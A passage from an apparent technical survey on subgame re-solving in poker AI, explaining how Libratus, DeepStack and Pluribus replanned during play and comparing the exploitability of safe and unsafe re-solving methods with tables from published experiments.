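The methods also played one another in larger versions of Goofspiel (seven cards) and Liar's dice (two dice each). The agent re-solved at every decision, looking only one step ahead and using a trained estimate of what would follow. Each method's score was its worst result against any opponent. In Goofspiel, unsafe re-solving did well and Maxmargin did poorly, with or without a prior. In Liar's dice it was the other way round. The opt-out gadget with the blueprint prior did well in both games.

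These matches are weaker evidence than the exploitability tests. Kubíček and colleagues describe the worst result against a few opponents as a very limited approximation of exploitability, since none of them was trying to exploit anyone. They leave full Texas hold'em to future work, as well as whether refined equilibria help as much when the agent also counts gifts.

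## How did Libratus and DeepStack replan repeatedly within one hand?

The methods described so far re-solve a subgame once and follow the solution to the end. In no-limit hold'em, the opponent may make a bet that the solution doesn't contain, and early in a hand the rest of the game is too large to solve in detail. Libratus and DeepStack dealt with both problems by replanning several times in each hand. Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, started from a blueprint and re-solved the later betting rounds. DeepStack, by a team based mainly at the University of Alberta, had no blueprint and re-solved at every decision.

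### How Libratus refined its blueprint

Libratus's blueprint came from an abstraction with about 10¹² decision points, compared with about 10¹⁶¹ in the full game. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Libratus* (2017) that the abstraction keeps every combination of cards separate in the first two betting rounds, so the blueprint is detailed there. In the third round it sorts 55 million combinations into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth it sorts 2.4 billion into 1.25 million.

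Libratus then played a hand as follows:

1. In the first two rounds, it followed the blueprint and rounded any unfamiliar bet to a nearby size.
2. When the third round began, it built a subgame for the rest of the hand, with many bet sizes and without merging any cards. It solved this subgame using the blueprint's estimates of what the opponent could expect with each hand.
3. Whenever the opponent bet, it built and solved a new subgame that started from that exact bet.
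4. It treated each solution as its new blueprint for the rest of the hand, until the next bet.

Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. Libratus also changed the bet sizes it considered from one subgame to the next, so the human players had to keep adapting.

Rounding bets in the first two rounds remained a weakness. To reduce it, Libratus picked out bet sizes during the match that its opponents used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It solved for these in the background and added the results to its strategy. Libratus needed a supercomputer for all this, using about 6 million core hours for the blueprint and about 3 million each for nested solving and the background improvements.

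### Replying to a bet that the blueprint lacks

Earlier poker programs handled unfamiliar bets by action translation, treating each one as a nearby bet in the blueprint. This does little harm when the two sizes are close, but the agent loses money when they are further apart. Suppose the opponent bets three quarters of the pot in the last round, and the blueprint has only bets of half the pot and the whole pot. An opponent who bluffs with worthless cards wins the pot if the agent folds and loses the bet if the agent calls. Against a bet of *x* times the pot, the agent must therefore call 1/(1 + *x*) of the time to stop bluffs from making a profit. That is 2/3 for half the pot, 4/7 for three quarters and 1/2 for the whole pot.

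If the program treats the bet as a whole-pot bet, it calls only half the time, and each bluff earns on average 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/8 of the pot. If it treats the bet as half the pot, it calls too often and loses too much to the opponent's strong hands. Choosing between the two sizes at random can bring the average calling rate to 4/7. But in any later rounds, the program will still play as if the pot were larger or smaller than it is.

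Nested solving computes a reply to the actual bet, for which it needs a limit on what the opponent may earn with each hand. Brown and Sandholm use the opponent's value just before the bet, assuming it chooses the best action in the blueprint. They don't use the opponent's value for making the bet against the blueprint, because the blueprint has no reply to that bet and the agent would have to create one by translation, which would introduce translation's errors. If the agent's reply keeps every hand within the limit, the opponent gains nothing by choosing a bet outside the blueprint over one in it. Brown and Sandholm found that the blueprint needs only a few near-optimal bets for these limits to be accurate.

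The limits are still estimates, so strict safety no longer holds. The short description in *Libratus* states that the result will be no worse than the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm's longer paper explicitly relaxes that guarantee for bets missing from the blueprint.

Unsafe re-solving can't start from an unfamiliar bet. The blueprint doesn't give the probability that the opponent makes the bet with each hand, which the agent needs to apply Bayes' rule. The agent has to go back to the point before the bet, add the bet to the opponent's options and solve that larger subgame. If the unfamiliar bet is the first action of the hand, the agent has to solve the whole game again.

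Brown and Sandholm compared nested solving with action translation in a form of hold'em with only the first two betting rounds. The opponent could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, while the agent's strategy came from a version without the 0.75 bet. Neither version merged any cards, so the test isolates the damage from the missing bet.

| How the agent replied to the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
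|---|---|
| Action translation | 1,465 |
| Opt-out payoff | 150.2 |
| Reach-Maxmargin, starting before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe re-solving, starting before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 119.1 |

Every form of re-solving removed about nine tenths of the exploitability, and the choice among them mattered far less. The translation method in the test picks randomly between neighbouring bet sizes, so the result isn't due to crude rounding. However, the test covers only one missing bet size in a small game.

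In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em, who shared $200,000 according to how well they did. It won by 147 mbb/h, with a statistical significance of 99.98%, and beat each of the four. Professionals consider 50 mbb/h a sizable margin. The match tested the whole program, so its result doesn't separate the contribution of nested solving from those of the blueprint and the background improvements.

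### How DeepStack plays without a blueprint

Burch's team had used re-solving to rebuild a strategy that had been computed and then deleted. DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) never computes a complete strategy. Whenever it has to act, it solves for a strategy from the current public state onwards, uses it for one action and throws it away. Its developers call this continual re-solving.

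Between decisions, DeepStack keeps only two lists of numbers. One is its own range, the probability of each hand it could hold given how it has played. The other contains the opponent's counterfactual values, one for each hand the opponent could hold. These values serve as the opt-out payoffs in the next solve. Each must be at least what the opponent can still achieve with that hand, but no more than the opponent could have earned by avoiding this public state.

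At the start of a hand, every set of private cards is equally likely, and an initial solve supplies the opponent's value for each one. DeepStack then updates the lists by three rules:

- **After its own action**, it updates its range by Bayes' rule, using the strategy it has just computed. It replaces the opponent's values with those that the solve gave for the chosen action.
- **After a chance event**, such as a new shared card, it removes the hands that have become impossible from its range. It takes the opponent's values for that card from the last solve.
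- **After an opponent's action**, it changes nothing.

DeepStack can ignore the opponent's action in its update, even though a raise is evidence of strong cards, because the stored value for each hand already covers the opponent's best available action. As long as DeepStack's reply holds the chosen action to no more than that value, the opponent gains nothing by choosing it, and Moravčík and colleagues prove that exploitability doesn't rise. Libratus, developed independently, sets its limits for unfamiliar bets in the same way. Because the update doesn't depend on the size of the opponent's bet, DeepStack doesn't need action translation.

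DeepStack also does not need to remember a range for the opponent. In the gadget game, the opponent chooses which hands to bring into the subgame, so each solve produces a suitable range from the values alone.

### One hand, step by step

This example uses a game with two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player puts in one chip and gets one private card. After a round of betting, a shared card appears and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. The agent acts first and holds a King. The strategies and values are illustrative, but the updates follow DeepStack's rules.

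| Event | Agent's range (Jack, Queen, King) | Opponent's values with a Jack, Queen, King (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.60, −0.10, +0.95 |
| Agent bets 1 chip | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | −1.00, −0.70, +1.30 |
| Opponent raises to 3 chips | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | −1.00, −0.70, +1.30 |
| Agent calls | 0, 1/5, 4/5 | −1.90, −1.70, +0.70 |
| Shared card is a Queen | 0, 1/9, 8/9 | −4.00, +4.50, −0.90 |

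In the strategy from the first solve, the agent bets 20% of the time with a Jack, 40% with a Queen and 80% with a King. When it bets, its range shifts to Jacks, Queens and Kings in the proportions 1 : 2 : 4. The agent holds a King, but it tracks all three cards because the opponent doesn't know which one it has.

When the opponent raises, neither list changes. The agent solves again from the raise onwards, using −1.00, −0.70 and +1.30 as the opt-out payoffs. The opponent would get −1.00 by folding a Jack, so the agent's reply must make raising with a Jack worth no more than that.

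Suppose the new solution folds every Jack and half the Queens, and calls with everything else. If the opponent has one of the Jacks, the agent will fold 3 times in 13. The opponent wins the two chips the agent has put in when the agent folds, and loses an average of 1.90 chips when the agent calls. Bluffing with a Jack therefore averages 3/13 × 2 − 10/13 × 1.90 = −1, which is no better than folding it.

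The agent calls with its King. Its range now has no Jacks, because the latest strategy would have folded them. The opponent's values are now the ones the solve gave for a call.

The shared card is a Queen. Before it appeared, the agent had a 1/10 chance of holding each of the two Queens and an 8/10 chance of holding a King. The agent can't hold the Queen on the table, so removing it and rescaling gives 1/9 for the other Queen and 8/9 for the Kings. The opponent's values come from the part of the last solve that dealt with a shared Queen. A Jack is now hopeless for the opponent, while a Queen would win.

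The next solve has to start from the last row of the table. If it started instead from the range of a blueprint that also called with Jacks, the solution might balance the agent's strong bets with bluffs from those Jacks. But the agent has already folded all its Jacks, so its bets would be stronger than in that solution, and an opponent who knew this could fold to them.

The opponent's values must also carry over from one solve to the next. If later solves let an opponent with a Jack average more than −1.90 after the call, raising with a Jack would become better than folding it, and the reply to the raise would no longer be safe. In general, each new solve must take its range and limits from the strategy the agent has actually been following, as updated by the last solve.

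### Why a position has no single value

Solving to the end of the hand is too slow at most decisions, so DeepStack has to stop its search early and estimate the rest, as a chess program does. But with hidden information, the value of each of a player's hands depends on both players' ranges, so DeepStack can't use one fixed value per position, or even one per hand.

Coin Toss shows why. If 60% of the coins the opponent plays are Heads, the agent's best reply is to guess Heads, so a Heads coin is worth −$1 to the opponent and a Tails coin is worth $1. If only 40% are Heads, the agent guesses Tails and the two values swap, even though the public state and the payoffs are the same.

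Using the values from an equilibrium doesn't solve the problem. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) illustrate this in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with Rock-Paper-Scissors+, in which the winner gets double when either player picks scissors. The agent should pick rock and paper two fifths of the time each, and scissors one fifth. Suppose the agent moves first, in secret, and its search stops right after its own move. If the opponent replies with its equilibrium strategy, all three moves average zero, so the search can't tell from these values which mixture is correct.

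DeepStack handles this by training a neural network to estimate values for any pair of ranges. The network's input is the size of the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges. Its output is a counterfactual value for every hand that either player might hold. During a solve, DeepStack repeats these steps, usually 1,000 times:

1. It works out both players' ranges at each point where the search stops, using the current strategies.
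2. It feeds those ranges to the network and gets back a value for every hand.
3. It uses the values to adjust the strategies earlier in the search, which changes the ranges for the next repetition.

A chess program needs to evaluate each end position only once, but DeepStack must re-evaluate it in every repetition because its value depends on the agent's current strategy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, for example, if that strategy picks rock too often, the estimated value of rock drops to account for an opponent who answers with paper.

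Before the fourth shared card appears, DeepStack searches to the end of the current betting round and relies on the network for later rounds. From the fourth card onwards, it can solve the rest of the hand. Stopping early reduces the game at the first decision from about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces it further to about 10⁷, which DeepStack can solve in under five seconds on a single graphics card.

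Brown, Sandholm and Amos solve the same problem without ranges as input. They let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the search stops. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, these could be "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", and the agent can protect itself against all three only by playing the correct mixture. They prove that with enough such strategies, any solution is part of an equilibrium of the full game. According to *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), a few are enough in practice, and the method was central to Pluribus, the first superhuman program for no-limit hold'em with more than two players. Student of Games (2023) is closer to DeepStack. It combines learned values with search in a single algorithm that plays chess and Go as well as poker.

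### Training the network

Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack on random poker situations that they had solved by computer, without using any human games. One network estimates values just after the fourth shared card. To train it, they solved 10 million situations, which took more than 175 years of processor time spread over 6,144 cores. A second network estimates values just after the first three shared cards. They trained it on 1 million situations, which they solved using the first network's estimates of the values after the fourth card.

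The training data had to include unreasonable ranges, because early iterations of a solve can produce very strange strategies. To generate a range, the team split the possible hands into a stronger and a weaker half, divided the probability between them at random, and repeated this within each half until every hand had its own probability.

On situations outside the training data, the average error was 0.026 of the pot for the fourth-card network and 0.034 for the network covering the first three cards. These are Huber losses, which penalise small errors less than large ones. The true errors may be smaller, because a situation can have several equilibria with different values, as Coin Toss does when exactly half the coins are Heads. A network's values can therefore be correct for one equilibrium and still differ from the solution in the test data.

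### How errors add up over a hand

Each solve uses values from the one before, so errors might be expected to snowball. Moravčík and colleagues prove that they only add up. Suppose that the network's estimates for the opponent's hands differ from the values in some equilibrium by a total of at most *ε*, and that each solve runs for *T* iterations. After *d* re-solves, the agent's exploitability is at most

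(*d* + 1) · *k*/√*T* + (2*d* + 1) · *j* · *ε*,

where *k* and *j* are constants that depend on the game and on where the search stops. Each re-solve adds *k*/√*T* because the solver stops before it has fully converged. It also adds up to 2*jε*, partly from the network's errors in the new solve and partly from errors in the values carried over from the last one.

With a good enough network and enough computation, the bound becomes as small as one likes, but it doesn't give a useful figure for DeepStack's actual exploitability. In the proof, *j* is the number of subgames beyond the point where the search stops. Before any shared cards appear, there are 22,100 possible sets of three cards to come, and each starts at least one such subgame.

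DeepStack also departs from the theory to save time or improve its play. It considers only a few bet sizes, so the guarantee no longer holds. It also stores the opponent's values from self-play instead of the best-response values that the proof requires. As in Burch's Leduc test, this substitution generally made the strategies less exploitable in small games, but the team had no proof that it is sound.

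The third departure is that DeepStack uses an estimate of the opponent's range, taken from the last solve, to speed up the computation for its first action in a betting round. If the opponent has already acted in the round, the estimate only changes how often the gadget game deals each hand, and the guarantee still holds. If DeepStack acts first, the gadget game forces the opponent to enter with a hand from the estimated range 90% of the time, which can make DeepStack exploitable if the estimate is wrong.

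### How DeepStack did against people and against an exploiter

In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries, whom the team had recruited through the International Federation of Poker. It won 492 mbb/h over 44,852 hands. Luck has a large effect on such results, so the team also used AIVAT, which subtracts an estimate of the luck in each hand without biasing the average. The adjusted win rate was 486 mbb/h, and the 95% margin of error fell from 220 to 40.

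The team had asked each player for 3,000 hands, but only 11 played that many. DeepStack beat ten of these by a statistically significant margin. It also led the eleventh by an estimated 70 mbb/h, but the margin of error was 119.

DeepStack isn't necessarily the stronger program, even though its margin was more than three times Libratus's. Libratus faced four specialists in this form of poker, who each played tens of thousands of hands and could look for weaknesses. DeepStack's opponents described themselves as professionals and played at most 3,000 hands each. Only the top three won prizes (5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars), so players who had fallen behind had little reason to play carefully.

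Winning matches is also weak evidence of low exploitability, so the team tested DeepStack against local best response, a simple program that Lisy and Bowling had run against older abstraction-based programs. Local best response is given its target's exact probabilities for every action, and it chooses its own actions by assuming that nobody will bet again.

Against DeepStack, local best response lost in all four settings the team tried, by 383 to 775 mbb/h. It lost by 602 mbb/h in the setting that concentrated on the round after the first three shared cards, where DeepStack relies most on its networks. So DeepStack doesn't have the flaws that this method easily found in older programs, but a better exploiter might still find weaknesses.

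### What does it mean for such a player to be safe?

Exploitability is a property of a fixed strategy, but a program that computes its strategy during play may play the same situation differently depending on which hands it has already played. Researchers used to measure such programs by recording their strategy for every situation in a table and computing the table's exploitability. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can give the wrong result.

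Their example is a variant of Matching Pennies. The opponent secretly picks Heads or Tails, and then a public coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, where it makes its own pick. The opponent wins 1 if the picks match and loses 1 if they differ. The agent can't be exploited as long as its chances of picking Heads in the two rooms average one half. It could pick Heads half the time in both rooms, for example, or always pick Heads in one and Tails in the other.

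A program could pick Heads in whichever room it visits first and Tails in the other, then keep those choices in all later matches. Either way, the finished table has Heads in one room and Tails in the other, so its exploitability is zero. But the program always picks Heads in its first match, so an opponent who also picks Heads is certain to win that match. After that the opponent can only break even, so the program's average loss over *k* matches is 1/*k*.

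Šustr and colleagues therefore define soundness by what a program earns in actual play. A program is (*k*, *ε*)-sound if, over any series of at least *k* matches and against any opponent, its expected average winnings are at least as high as if it had followed a fixed strategy with an exploitability of at most *ε*. It is *ε*-sound if this holds from the first match onwards. In his thesis, Schmid describes this as extending approximate equilibrium from fixed strategies to programs that search during play. A program that follows a fixed strategy is *ε*-sound exactly when its exploitability is at most *ε*.

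Checking this definition directly means considering every possible series of matches, so Šustr and colleagues also give conditions that are easier to work with. The weakest requires each answer to agree with some equilibrium, not necessarily the same one each time. With hidden information, this condition guarantees nothing. In the two-room game, "always Heads" in the first room belongs to one equilibrium, and "Heads half the time" in the second room belongs to another. A player who combines them picks Heads three quarters of the time, and an opponent who always picks Heads wins an average of 0.5.

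Online Outcome Sampling (2015) had this fault. It runs self-play on the whole game, with extra effort on the current situation, and uses the result to choose its next action. Its designers had claimed that it would approach an equilibrium as search time increased. Šustr and colleagues imitated it in the two-room game, with one run of self-play for each room. Each run alone produced a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.001, but the strategy combined from both was still exploitable by 0.17 after a million iterations. They had chosen starting conditions that made the runs likely to settle on different equilibria, so the size of the effect isn't typical, but nothing in the algorithm prevents the effect.

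The strongest condition requires all of a program's answers to come from a single approximate equilibrium, the same one in every match. A program that meets it is *ε*-sound, and a table of its answers gives the right exploitability. The program doesn't need to compute the whole equilibrium in advance. In safe continual re-solving, the range and values passed from one solve to the next keep the answers consistent, even though the program never stores a complete strategy.

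Šustr and colleagues name DeepStack and Libratus as the standard examples. The description fits DeepStack in one important respect, because its computation is deterministic and gives the same probabilities whenever the same situation comes up. But because DeepStack takes shortcuts, nobody knows how large *ε* is. Libratus kept adding replies to its opening strategy during the match in response to its opponents' bets, so the description fits its re-solving better than the program as a whole.

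## When does unsafe re-solving do as well as safe re-solving?

In eight of the nine tests that Brown and Sandholm ran on mid-sized poker games in 2017, unsafe re-solving gave a less exploitable strategy than either the opt-out method or Maxmargin. In the ninth, its strategy was almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

The tests used cut-down versions of no-limit hold'em, small enough for a computer to work out exploitability. Flop hold'em stops after the second betting round, with three shared cards. A full strategy takes up 1.1 GB for the small version of this game and 4 GB for the large one. Turn hold'em adds a fourth shared card and a third betting round, and a full strategy for it takes up 35 GB.

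For each game, Brown and Sandholm made three blueprints that differ only in how coarsely they group hands in the last betting round. In that round of flop hold'em, a player can face 1,286,792 combinations of private and shared cards for each sequence of bets. The blueprints sort these into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups and play every hand in a group the same way. In turn hold'em, they sort about 55 million combinations into 200, 2,000 or 20,000 groups. They merge no hands in earlier rounds. Re-solving began once the last shared cards appeared. The figures below are exploitability in mbb/h.

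| Game | Groups of hands | Blueprint | Unsafe | Opt-out payoff | Maxmargin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.69 | 14.68 | 60.16 | 30.05 |
| Small flop hold'em | 2,000 | 37.37 | 3.96 | 17.79 | 13.99 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.13 | 0.55 | 5.41 | 4.34 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 65.59 | 179.6 | 134.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.22 | 101.7 | 77.89 |
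| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.41 | 396.8 | 23.11 | 19.50 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 427.6 |
| Turn hold'em | 2,000 | 465.1 | 85.95 | 321.5 | 299.6 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.34 | 251.8 | 234.4 |

Leaving out the one failure, unsafe re-solving removed between 77% and 94% of the blueprint's exploitability. The opt-out method removed between 27% and 52%. (In the conference version of the paper, Brown and Sandholm print every figure in the third row ten times higher. That would make the finest blueprint for the small game the worst of the three, so the lower figures are probably right.)

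### Why beliefs about the opponent's hands often help

The safe methods defend against every hand the opponent could hold in the subgame, including hands with which no sensible opponent would have reached it. Unsafe re-solving mostly ignores those hands because the blueprint gives them little or no probability.

A change to Coin Toss shows how much this can help. Suppose a Heads coin sells for $2 instead of $0.50. The opponent can earn at most $1 by playing it, so they will always sell it. A Tails coin still sells for −$0.50 and the agent's blueprint is unchanged, so an opponent who plays well against the blueprint will play every Tails coin.

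Under those beliefs, any coin in play must be Tails, so an agent using unsafe re-solving always guesses Tails. This strategy is optimal. The opponent now loses $1 by playing a Tails coin, so they do better to sell everything, and the agent's exploitability is zero.

The opt-out method still has to hold the opponent to an average of $0 for playing a Heads coin, so the agent must guess Heads at least half the time. The opponent then earns between $0 and $0.50 from playing a Tails coin. The agent's exploitability is between $0.25 and $0.50, all of it from guarding against a move the opponent would never make.

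The poker blueprints probably gave good estimates of the opponent's hands, because those estimates depend on the earlier betting rounds, where the blueprints did not merge any hands. The limits in the safe methods were loose because they depend on the last round. There the blueprints treated thousands of different hands alike, which lets a best-responding opponent win a lot. A strategy could therefore stay within the limits and still be poor.

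Where the subgame starts may also matter. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) notes that unsafe re-solving typically gives low exploitability in two-player games when it starts just after a chance event with many possible outcomes. A likely reason is that the opponent must choose their earlier moves before knowing which subgame will come up, so they can exploit only the agent's average error across the possible subgames.

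In the version of Coin Toss with two guessing subgames, for example, an agent with 50–50 beliefs might always guess Heads in one subgame and always guess Tails in the other. Each choice is bad on its own, but together they mean that the opponent earns $0 on average by playing, whichever way the coin landed. The agent can then lose $0.25 a game. If it makes the same mistake in both subgames by always guessing Heads, the errors don't offset each other and it can lose $0.75.

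### Why the failures are hard to foresee

In the failed test, unsafe re-solving had an exploitability of 396.8 mbb/h, over half of what a player loses by folding every hand. Nothing about the setup suggested this would happen. The method had worked well in the same game with two rougher blueprints, and in the small version of the game with the same number of groups. Brown and Sandholm call the result an example of the method's variability and don't identify a cause.

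One possible cause is near-ties, which made re-solving in Coin Toss sensitive to small errors in the agent's beliefs. This would fit with the 2026 tests by Kubíček and colleagues, in which unsafe re-solving got worse as the blueprint improved, and with the Leduc result, where it worsened an almost exact equilibrium. But in small flop hold'em, unsafe re-solving gave its best result with the best blueprint, so the quality of the blueprint doesn't reliably predict when unsafe re-solving will do badly.

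A program that re-solves unsafely can't detect from its own calculations that its strategy has become more exploitable, because the new strategy looks at least as good as the old one given the program's beliefs. Detecting the problem requires computing a best response to the program's strategy across the whole game. Brown and Sandholm could do this for games of a few gigabytes, but full no-limit hold'em, where a program would use the method, is too large.

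### Estimating what the opponent would earn in equilibrium

Brown and Sandholm's compromise keeps the opt-out gadget but changes its payoffs. An opponent who opts out receives an estimate of what they would earn if both players played optimally, instead of what they could earn against the blueprint.

The ideal version uses *σ**, the least exploitable strategy that the agent could reach by changing only its play in the subgames. Suppose the agent doesn't know *σ** but knows the opponent's counterfactual best-response value against *σ** for every hand at the start of each subgame. If the agent uses these values as opt-out payoffs, any solution will be no more exploitable than *σ**, by the same argument as in the safety theorem.

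In the original Coin Toss, these values are $0.50 for Heads and −$0.50 for Tails, whereas the blueprint gave limits of $0 and $0.50. The new limits equal the selling prices. They require the agent to guess Heads at least 1/4 of the time and Tails at least 3/4 of the time, which rules out forfeiting. The agent must therefore guess Heads exactly 1/4 of the time, the optimum that every earlier method missed.

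In a large game, the agent has to estimate these values. Brown and Sandholm used what the opponent could earn in the blueprint's own abstraction if the opponent also had to treat merged hands alike. An abstraction can be much better for estimating values than for producing strategies. In flop hold'em, an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game produced strategies that an opponent could beat by 112 mbb/h in one seat and 21 mbb/h in the other. But its estimate for the value of the better seat was 35 mbb/h, close to the true value of about 37 mbb/h under perfect play.

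This is probably because the abstraction handicaps both players in the same way. Neither can exploit the other's crude play, so the errors largely cancel in the value. They stop cancelling when a real opponent, who can tell all the hands apart, plays against the resulting strategy. However, 35 and 37 are averages over all hands, while re-solving needs a value for each hand, and those individual values may be less accurate.

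Brown and Sandholm prove a bound that depends on the worst of these errors. If every estimate is within Δ of the true value, and the game has no private actions, Maxmargin with estimated payoffs gives a strategy whose exploitability is at most

exp(*σ**) + 2Δ,

where exp(*σ**) is the exploitability of *σ**. The proof first notes that *σ** exceeds the estimated limits by at most Δ for any hand. Maxmargin looks for the strategy with the best smallest margin, so its solution can't exceed them by more than that either. The limits may themselves be too high by Δ, so the opponent can gain at most 2Δ with any hand, and this carries back to the start of the game.

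The agent gives up the guarantee of being no more exploitable than the blueprint. Suppose the Coin Toss blueprint is already optimal, but the agent estimates the value of Heads at 40 cents instead of 50. Then no strategy can meet both limits. With Maxmargin, the agent guesses Heads 27.5% of the time, which misses each limit by 5 cents. The agent was unexploitable before re-solving, but can now lose 2.5 cents a game. This is well within the bound of 20 cents, but worse than not re-solving.

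Brown and Sandholm mention that the agent can restore the guarantee by adding the original limits as constraints. In Coin Toss with the original blueprint, those limits would force the agent to guess Heads at least half the time. Even with perfect estimates, it could then lose $0.25 a game.

Estimated payoffs have become common despite the risk. DeepStack used self-play values for the same purpose, and in 2026 Kubicek and colleagues chose estimates for their policy-gradient method because estimates are less conservative.

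### Random payoffs for uncertain estimates

A solver that treats estimates as exact limits can give up a large gain to avoid exceeding one of them slightly. Brown and Sandholm give an example in which the opponent has two possible hands, with estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy holds the hands to 0.99 and 9.99, and the other holds them to 1.01 and 0. The safe methods pick the first strategy because the second exceeds a limit by 0.01, even though the estimates are unlikely to be that accurate.

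Their remedy is to make each opt-out payoff random, centred on the estimate. In the gadget game, the opponent sees this payoff before deciding whether to enter, but the agent doesn't. The opponent will sometimes see a low payoff and enter with a hand that would normally opt out, so the agent benefits from making that hand worth less.

If the two hands in the example are equally likely and the payoffs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the opponent averages about 5.89 against the first strategy and 5.70 against the second, so the agent now prefers the second. With a very small standard deviation, the method is much like the ordinary opt-out gadget. With a very large one, the agent minimises the opponent's total across all hands and ignores individual limits.

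In the poker tests, Brown and Sandholm set the standard deviation for each hand to the gap between its estimated value and what a best response could actually earn against the blueprint. The estimates therefore constrain the solution least where the blueprint is weakest. The table shows exploitability in mbb/h and repeats the unsafe results for comparison. The results in the last column also account for gifts, divided among subgames as the theory requires.

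| Game | Groups of hands | Unsafe | Estimated payoffs | Estimated and random | Estimated, random and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 14.68 | 11.66 | 10.44 | 10.21 |
| Small flop hold'em | 2,000 | 3.96 | 6.26 | 6.25 | 5.80 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 0.55 | 2.42 | 3.43 | 2.26 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 65.59 | 52.62 | 49.56 | 49.33 |
| Large flop hold'em | 2,000 | 38.22 | 41.93 | 38.98 | 38.52 |
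| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 396.8 | 30.09 | 10.54 | 9.84 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 130.4 | 120.6 | 119.4 | 116.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 2,000 | 85.95 | 89.43 | 87.83 | 85.80 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 79.34 | 76.44 | 74.35 | 72.59 |

The full combination beat unsafe re-solving in six of the nine tests and trailed it by less than 2 mbb/h in the other three. It also avoided the failure in large flop hold'em, and no version with estimated payoffs was more exploitable than the blueprint. In these games, the agent could therefore get nearly all the benefit of unsafe re-solving without its worst result.

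The theory only partly explains this success. Its bound is for Maxmargin, but the tests used the opt-out gadget, which Brown and Sandholm found does far better with estimates. The nine tests also covered only three related poker games, so they don't show how bad the estimates might be in other games.

### Why Pluribus used unsafe search

Two years after Libratus, Brown and Sandholm went back to unsafe re-solving for Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus tracks the probability that each player holds each of the 1,326 possible hands. At the end of a betting round, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, assuming its opponents have been following the strategy it computed for their positions.

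According to Brown and Sandholm, safe methods tend to do worse than "modern, careful unsafe search" in head-to-head play, and unsafe search is about four times faster. It is faster because it skips hands with zero probability. In six-player poker, players fold most hands at their first action, so only a small fraction remain possible later. A safe method also has to plan for the hands that would have been folded.

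Unsafe re-solving also gave up less safety with six players, because the safety guarantees cover only two-player zero-sum games. In a six-player game, even an exact equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player from losing.

As a precaution, Pluribus always solves from the start of the current betting round, even if several players have already acted. The solver keeps Pluribus's past actions with its actual hand fixed but lets the opponents choose differently anywhere in the round, so its beliefs can be wrong only about earlier rounds. Where the search stops early, it also lets all the remaining players, including Pluribus, choose among four strategies: the blueprint and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising.

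Each later betting round starts with new shared cards, so Pluribus usually searches just after a chance event with many outcomes. Brown and Sandholm count this as further protection, citing their 2017 experiments. But the 396.8 mbb/h failure also came just after a chance event with 1,755 outcomes, so the protection isn't reliable.

### What winning matches can and cannot show

Low exploitability limits what any opponent can win, while a match result covers only the opponents the agent played. The two measures can rank strategies in opposite orders. In the original Coin Toss, always guessing Heads does better than the optimal strategy against an opponent who follows the blueprint, but far worse against a best response. So unsafe search could win more head-to-head, as Brown and Sandholm claim, even if it is more exploitable. They give no measurements for that claim in the supplement to the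 Pluribus paper, explaining that testing each of the program's innovations separately would have cost too much.

Pluribus beat strong players in two experiments. In one, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million. It won 47.7 mbb per hand with a standard error of 25.0, which is significant at the 95% level in the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used, though a two-sided interval would just include zero. In the other, five copies of Pluribus played against one human at a time. The two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, played 5,000 hands each and lost 32.7 mbb per hand on average, with a standard error of 14.9.

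These results show that unsafe search was good enough to beat experts who had little time to look for weaknesses. No professional in the first experiment played more than 9,121 hands, and the players couldn't use software to plan their strategy during play. Brown and Sandholm also accepted some extra exploitability by having Pluribus play the strategy from its solver's last iteration instead of the average over all iterations that the theory calls for. They judged that strategy too unpredictable to exploit in practice.

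Li and Huang tested safeguards with several players more directly, though in much smaller games. With the standard opt-out gadget, 29% of updates did harm in three-player Kuhn poker and 2% did in three-player Leduc. Without any safeguard, 80% and 12% did, so the gadget helped even though its guarantee doesn't apply to these games.

Li and Huang also propose a check to run after each re-solve. It computes each opponent's best response inside the subgame, uses this to calculate an upper limit on the possible harm, and keeps the blueprint if the limit is too high. The check stopped every harmful update in their tests, but it rejected many harmless ones in Kuhn poker, where it accepted only 41% of the gadget's updates. In Leduc it accepted 86%. With six players the check took 27 seconds, while the re-solve took 170 minutes. Li and Huang suggest adding it to programs like Pluribus, but their tests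 cover only Kuhn and Leduc poker.

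## Can re-solving be protected without an opt-out payoff?

An agent that re-solves from its updated beliefs can limit the damage without an opt-out payoff. It can choose at random among many solutions, so that the opponent can't predict its reply. It can also keep its new strategy close to the old one, so that a wrong belief can't change its play much.

### Following a randomly chosen iteration

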